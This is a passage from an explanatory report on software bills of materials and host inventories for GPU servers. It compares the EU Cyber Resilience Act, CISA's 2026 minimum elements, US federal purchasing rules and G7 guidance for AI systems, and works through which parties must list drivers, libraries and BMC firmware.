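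This is a good reason not to treat the number of warnings as a measure of risk. For the same reason, an organisation should use the same tools when it compares results over time, or it may mistake a change of scanner for a change in security.

More detail in each entry can reduce unnecessary warnings. In Alexopoulos and colleagues' study of ten libraries, checking provenance and reachability removed 93% of the warnings that version numbers alone had produced. Few organisations could repeat that analysis for every package, but recording exact distribution revisions and VEX statements would give them some of the same benefit. However, a supplier may wrongly state in VEX that its product is not affected.

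### Keeping the inventory current

An inventory can be out of date within hours if somebody changes a driver or turns off ECC. A wheel with a particular hash never changes, so its SBOM stays as accurate as it was on the day of the build. The host's list, however, must be updated after every restart, driver change or firmware update, and at regular intervals to catch unreported changes.

Advisories change too, even when the software does not. A server that had no known driver flaws on 29 September 2026 could have had dozens the next day. If the operator has a stored inventory, a scanner can compare it with new advisories every day without accessing the servers. Without one, the operator would have to check what was on each machine whenever NVIDIA published a bulletin.

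Automated readings, such as those from a BMC, can be wrong or incomplete. An inventory should record a failed reading as unknown and keep the date of the last successful one. Leaving the old value without a date would make the record look more reliable than it is.

### Revealing targets to attackers

A list of unpatched machines would be useful to an attacker. Larson warns that even an SBOM inside a wheel can reveal details of the build machine, such as its operating system and, less often, its file paths. Developers can check for private paths before publishing a wheel.

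Attackers learn little from the rest of a public wheel's SBOM, because anyone can download the wheel and examine its libraries, as Alexopoulos and colleagues did for thousands of packages. Omitting the SBOM mainly hinders users, who are less likely than attackers to do that analysis.

The list for the running server is more sensitive because it could include BMC addresses, old firmware versions and the names of people who can start containers. The operator should restrict access to it and give customers only what they need, such as the oldest driver version in use on shared machines. Customers then have to trust the operator's summary unless attestation is available.

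### Isolation and faster updates

Separating tenants may protect an operator more than an inventory, which doesn't itself stop attacks. A customer with a whole server is safe from Rowhammer attacks by other tenants, including GPUThor, which has no CVE. Separation also helps against unannounced flaws, which a version check can't detect. If NHN Cloud's attacker used an unknown flaw, restricting who could start containers might have helped more than a perfect list of drivers.

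Updating every machine promptly can also protect an operator who has no detailed inventory. A small laboratory with three GPU servers could install each new driver and firmware release when it comes out, without matching individual CVEs. It would still need to keep a minimal inventory by checking that all three servers were running the new driver.

A full record is more useful when an operator has more machines. Installing the July 2026 firmware takes about 80 minutes on each DGX H100, so updating 100 of them takes about 133 hours of machine time, plus restarts and the work of moving customers elsewhere. An operator who knows which servers have the vulnerable firmware, and which of those are shared between customers, can update the shared ones first.

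There appears to be no published study comparing break-ins at GPU operators with and without full inventories, so the size of the benefit is unknown. For an operator with limited time, it seems sensible to separate untrusted tenants and install driver updates first. A short list of the running driver, the Container Toolkit, the BMC firmware, the GPU model and the ECC and IOMMU settings would support both tasks. The full 13-row record makes more sense for a provider with many shared machines, or for a customer who has to show what was running on a particular day.

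## What laws and official guidance require to be listed

European law will soon require most sellers of software and hardware to keep a software bill of materials (SBOM), a list of the components in a product. The list only has to cover components the product uses directly, and the seller may keep it private. American guidance recommends a much deeper list but is voluntary. Neither gives a company that rents a GPU server a general right to know what is running on it.

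### The Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) covers "products with digital elements", which are software or hardware that can connect to a device or network. These include a GPU, its driver, and a server with its firmware. The act mainly binds manufacturers, meaning whoever markets such a product under their own name.

Each manufacturer must draw up a machine-readable SBOM "covering at the very least the top-level dependencies". If a company sells a program that requires PyTorch and NumPy, those two packages are top-level dependencies. OpenBLAS is one level down, inside NumPy, and cuBLAS is two levels below PyTorch, which obtains it through `cuda-toolkit`. The company could leave both out of its SBOM and still meet the legal minimum, whereas an ordinary dependency audit with pip-audit would at least list cuBLAS.

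The levels are counted from the product, so a company that sold its own build of NumPy would have to list OpenBLAS.

The European Union rules also give manufacturers duties that cover components the SBOM can omit. Manufacturers must take care when they include other people's components, even free ones, and must deal with flaws in them. A manufacturer that finds a flaw in a component must report it to the maintainer and share any fix it has written. It would struggle to do this for OpenBLAS if its records listed NumPy but not the libraries NumPy depends on, which is a good reason to list more than the minimum. The European Commission can specify the SBOM's format and elements, so the minimum may become more detailed.

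The SBOM is part of the product's technical documentation. A market surveillance authority that needs the SBOM to check compliance can demand it, but the manufacturer doesn't have to publish it or give it to customers.

### Reporting exploited flaws

The EU Cyber Resilience Act's main duties, including the SBOM requirement, apply from 11 December 2027. Manufacturers have had to report exploited flaws since 11 September 2026, according to the European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026). DIGITALEUROPE, a trade association, asked in *Digital omnibus a first step and what must come next now* (2026) for the Act's dates to depend on when technical standards become available. However, the law firm Orrick still gave the December 2027 date in its September summary, *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026).

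A manufacturer that learns of an attack using a flaw in its product has 24 hours to send an early warning to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. A fuller notice is due within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days after a fix or workaround becomes available. NVIDIA sells GPUs in the EU, so if it established that an attacker had used a driver flaw at Gwangju, it would probably have had to report this even though the break-in was in South Korea. Such reports go to the authorities, so outsiders may not know whether NVIDIA sent one.

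From December 2027, manufacturers must also publicly describe the flaws they have fixed once an update is available. This could reduce silent fixes, although a manufacturer could still argue that a particular crash is not an exploitable flaw. The description must let users identify the affected product, but "NVIDIA CUDA Toolkit" might well satisfy that rule even though pip-audit would find no match for `nvidia-nvjpeg-cu12`.

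### Open-source developers and cloud providers

In the European Union, the manufacturer's duties don't cover open-source software that its developers don't monetise, or people who contribute code to somebody else's project. OpenBLAS's developers therefore don't appear to need an SBOM. The duties can apply to a project that charges more for technical support than it costs to provide.

Foundations and companies that provide lasting support for open-source software intended for commercial use may count as "stewards". Stewards have lighter duties than manufacturers and can't be fined under the Act. The foundation that supports PyTorch may be a steward. NVIDIA probably can't use either exception for cuBLAS because the library, though free to download, is closed-source and part of a hardware business.

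The Act covers only some cloud services. A remote service falls under it if a product cannot work without that service and the product's manufacturer designed the service or had it designed. The server software behind a smart door lock is an example. Rented servers generally fall under a separate law, the NIS2 directive, which deals with how medium-sized and large providers manage security risks.

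The hypervisor on a rented server may still be covered as a product. Under the Act, hypervisors normally require an outside assessment, and a company that sells one will need an SBOM for it. A cloud provider that writes a hypervisor only for its own data centres doesn't seem to be placing it on the market, so it may have no such duty. The Commission published guidance on the Act in July 2026, but it is not binding, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission adopted Guidance on implementation of Cyber Resilience Act*.

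### The American minimum elements

In 2021 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) published the first official minimum elements for an SBOM. An SBOM had to include seven data fields and, as in the EU, only top-level dependencies. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, took over the work and released a draft revision for public comment, *2025 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2025). CISA and 17 partner agencies from 14 countries published the final version, *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), on 29 July 2026. It replaces the NTIA document.

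The new version asks for every component, including the dependencies of dependencies. CISA's test is that a reader who does not find a component in the SBOM should be able to conclude that a new flaw in that component does not affect them. A top-level list fails this test because a component missing from the list may still be in the software. An SBOM for SciPy 1.7.2 would have needed an entry for OpenBLAS to pass.

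Several of the other changes matter for native code. There are now 17 fields, including a hash of each component and at least one identifier that can be looked up in a database. If a program contains two different copies of OpenBLAS, the SBOM should list each separately. Firmware counts as a component. Whoever writes the SBOM should state whether missing information is unknown or deliberately withheld. maturin does not yet do this, and silently omits libraries it can't identify.

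None of the 17 fields in CISA's document is for a hardware setting such as ECC. CISA also leaves open how often cloud providers should supply SBOMs, because their software changes frequently. The document creates no new requirements, so an SBOM has to follow it only if a contract or another rule requires it.

### Federal purchasing

US purchasing policy has moved away from a single requirement. A 2022 policy required companies selling software to the government to attest that they followed certain secure development practices. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets policy for federal agencies, withdrew that policy on 23 January 2026. Vought (2026), in *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*, calls the old process "unproven and burdensome" and criticises it for neglecting insecure hardware.

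Each agency now sets its own rules. It may require an SBOM by contract, and for a cloud platform the contract should cover the "runtime production environment", meaning the software running the service. Of the rules covered here, this comes closest to the host list a GPU customer would need, but an agency can choose not to ask for it. Agencies must keep a complete inventory of their own software and hardware, though Vought doesn't specify how deep the inventory should go.

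Suppliers may therefore face different demands from different buyers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements, Directs Agency-Led and Risk-Based Approach* (2026) expects that agencies could write their own templates for software and hardware lists. The Golden Dome missile defence programme already wants more than most, and Greenberg Traurig's *Software Bill of Materials Guidance for Government Contractors* (2025) advises companies interested in it to prepare component-level lists covering their whole supply chain.

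### SBOMs for AI

In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a voluntary set of minimum elements for AI systems, to be used alongside those of an ordinary SBOM. Most of the 50 fields concern models, datasets and the SBOM itself, and only two are in the infrastructure group. The table shows the fields most relevant to libraries, hardware and infrastructure.

| Field | What it should contain |
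|---|---|
| System components | Models, databases and other software in the AI system |
| Model description | Among other details, the packages, libraries and frameworks the model depends on |
| Dependency relationship | Which component includes another, or derives from it, as with a backported version |
| Infrastructure software | Firmware, third-party libraries, frameworks, runtime environments and similar software needed to run the system |
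| Infrastructure hardware | A link to an existing hardware bill of materials |
| Vulnerability referencing | A link to information about known flaws in the model or system |

The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group's guidance does not name drivers, but a GPU driver clearly fits under its infrastructure software field. Whether BMC firmware fits is less certain, because the field covers software "specifically required" to run an AI system, and a BMC manages a server regardless of what the server is used for. The hardware field is useful only if a hardware list already exists to link to. Without one, an SBOM could follow the guidance and still not show whether the GPU has GDDR6 memory or HBM.

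### A company that rents a GPU server

Suppose a company in the EU rents a GPU server and runs PyTorch and NumPy on it for its own research. The company installed both packages from PyPI, and NumPy's wheel contains OpenBLAS. The provider bought the server from a manufacturer whose BMC firmware is based on AMI's MegaRAC. The table shows what the Cyber Resilience Act would probably require if all these products went on sale after 11 December 2027.

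| Component | Who must list it | What the list must include | Who must disclose it to the renting company |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBLAS | Nobody | Nothing | Nobody |
| GPU driver | NVIDIA | The driver's top-level dependencies | Nobody |
| BMC firmware | The server's manufacturer, and AMI for MegaRAC | Each product's top-level dependencies | Nobody |

Nobody has to list OpenBLAS, because its developers and NumPy's appear to be exempt and the renting company isn't selling a product. If the company sold a phone app that relied on its PyTorch service, it would become a manufacturer and would need an SBOM for the app and the service. The SBOM would have to include NumPy but could still omit OpenBLAS.

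NVIDIA's SBOM would describe what is inside a driver release, but not which release the provider has installed. The Act doesn't require the provider to list the installed release. The provider also has no right to see NVIDIA's SBOM, even though it is NVIDIA's customer.

The BMC's lighttpd web server is a component of MegaRAC, so AMI would probably have to list it, but the manufacturer of the physical server might list only MegaRAC. Someone with both lists could connect a lighttpd flaw to that server, which might not be possible from either list alone. European Union rules require AMI to give companies that build MegaRAC into their own products the information they need to meet their security duties. That information might include the presence of lighttpd, but the rules don't clearly entitle those companies to the full SBOM.

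The lack of a disclosure rule matters most for the BMC firmware, the only one of the three that the renting company can't normally check for itself. A deeper SBOM for the company's own software wouldn't cover the firmware, because it isn't one of that software's dependencies. The company would have to ask for information about the firmware in its contract with the provider.

In the United States, the company would also depend on its contract. A federal agency renting the same server could ask for an SBOM of the runtime production environment, which should include the driver on the host. It is unclear whether that SBOM would include the BMC firmware, so the agency would be wise to name the firmware in the contract.

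### Should deeper lists be mandatory?

CISA and its partners make the strongest official case for listing indirect dependencies. They explain that the 2021 limit reflected what SBOM tools could do rather than what people needed to make security decisions. The research on Python packages supports them. For example, a company selling a program that required scppin could meet the EU minimum without listing igraph or its vulnerable copy of libxml2. CISA's document recommends listing indirect dependencies but does not call for a law requiring it.

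Cost is the main objection. Vought argues that the old US process put compliance ahead of real investment in security, and DIGITALEUROPE wants the EU to simplify its Act. Neither is specifically about how deep an SBOM should go. Lipner, who directs the software security industry group SAFECode, disputes Vought's complaint in *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation*. SAFECode did not find the attestations especially burdensome and was more concerned that they covered too few practices. A company with a mature security programme would already have most of the evidence, but a small supplier might not.

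CISA's confidence in current tools is only partly justified for machine learning software, because auditwheel can't identify libraries that developers compile from source or link statically. If full lists became mandatory soon, someone would have to write many of the entries for these libraries by hand. Allowing manufacturers to mark an entry as unknown would make the requirement easier to meet but would leave some gaps.

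The EU's legislators accepted the argument about volunteers when they exempted unpaid projects, but someone still has to do the work. If a rule required SBOMs to list every level of dependencies, every company selling a product with NumPy would have to find out which OpenBLAS version it contained. It would take much less work overall for NumPy's developers to publish one accurate SBOM, and the companies that benefit could pay for it.

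The legislators also let manufacturers keep their SBOMs private. They don't give a reason, but protecting trade secrets is a likely one. That is a weak reason to withhold SBOMs for wheels on PyPI, whose contents are already public. It is stronger for BMC firmware, where a full list could reveal a company's suppliers and design choices. CISA allows access controls but lets customers treat an SBOM as incomplete if its author withholds essential information. Requiring suppliers to share full lists confidentially with business customers would answer much of the trade-secret objection, but suppliers would still have to pay for preparing them.
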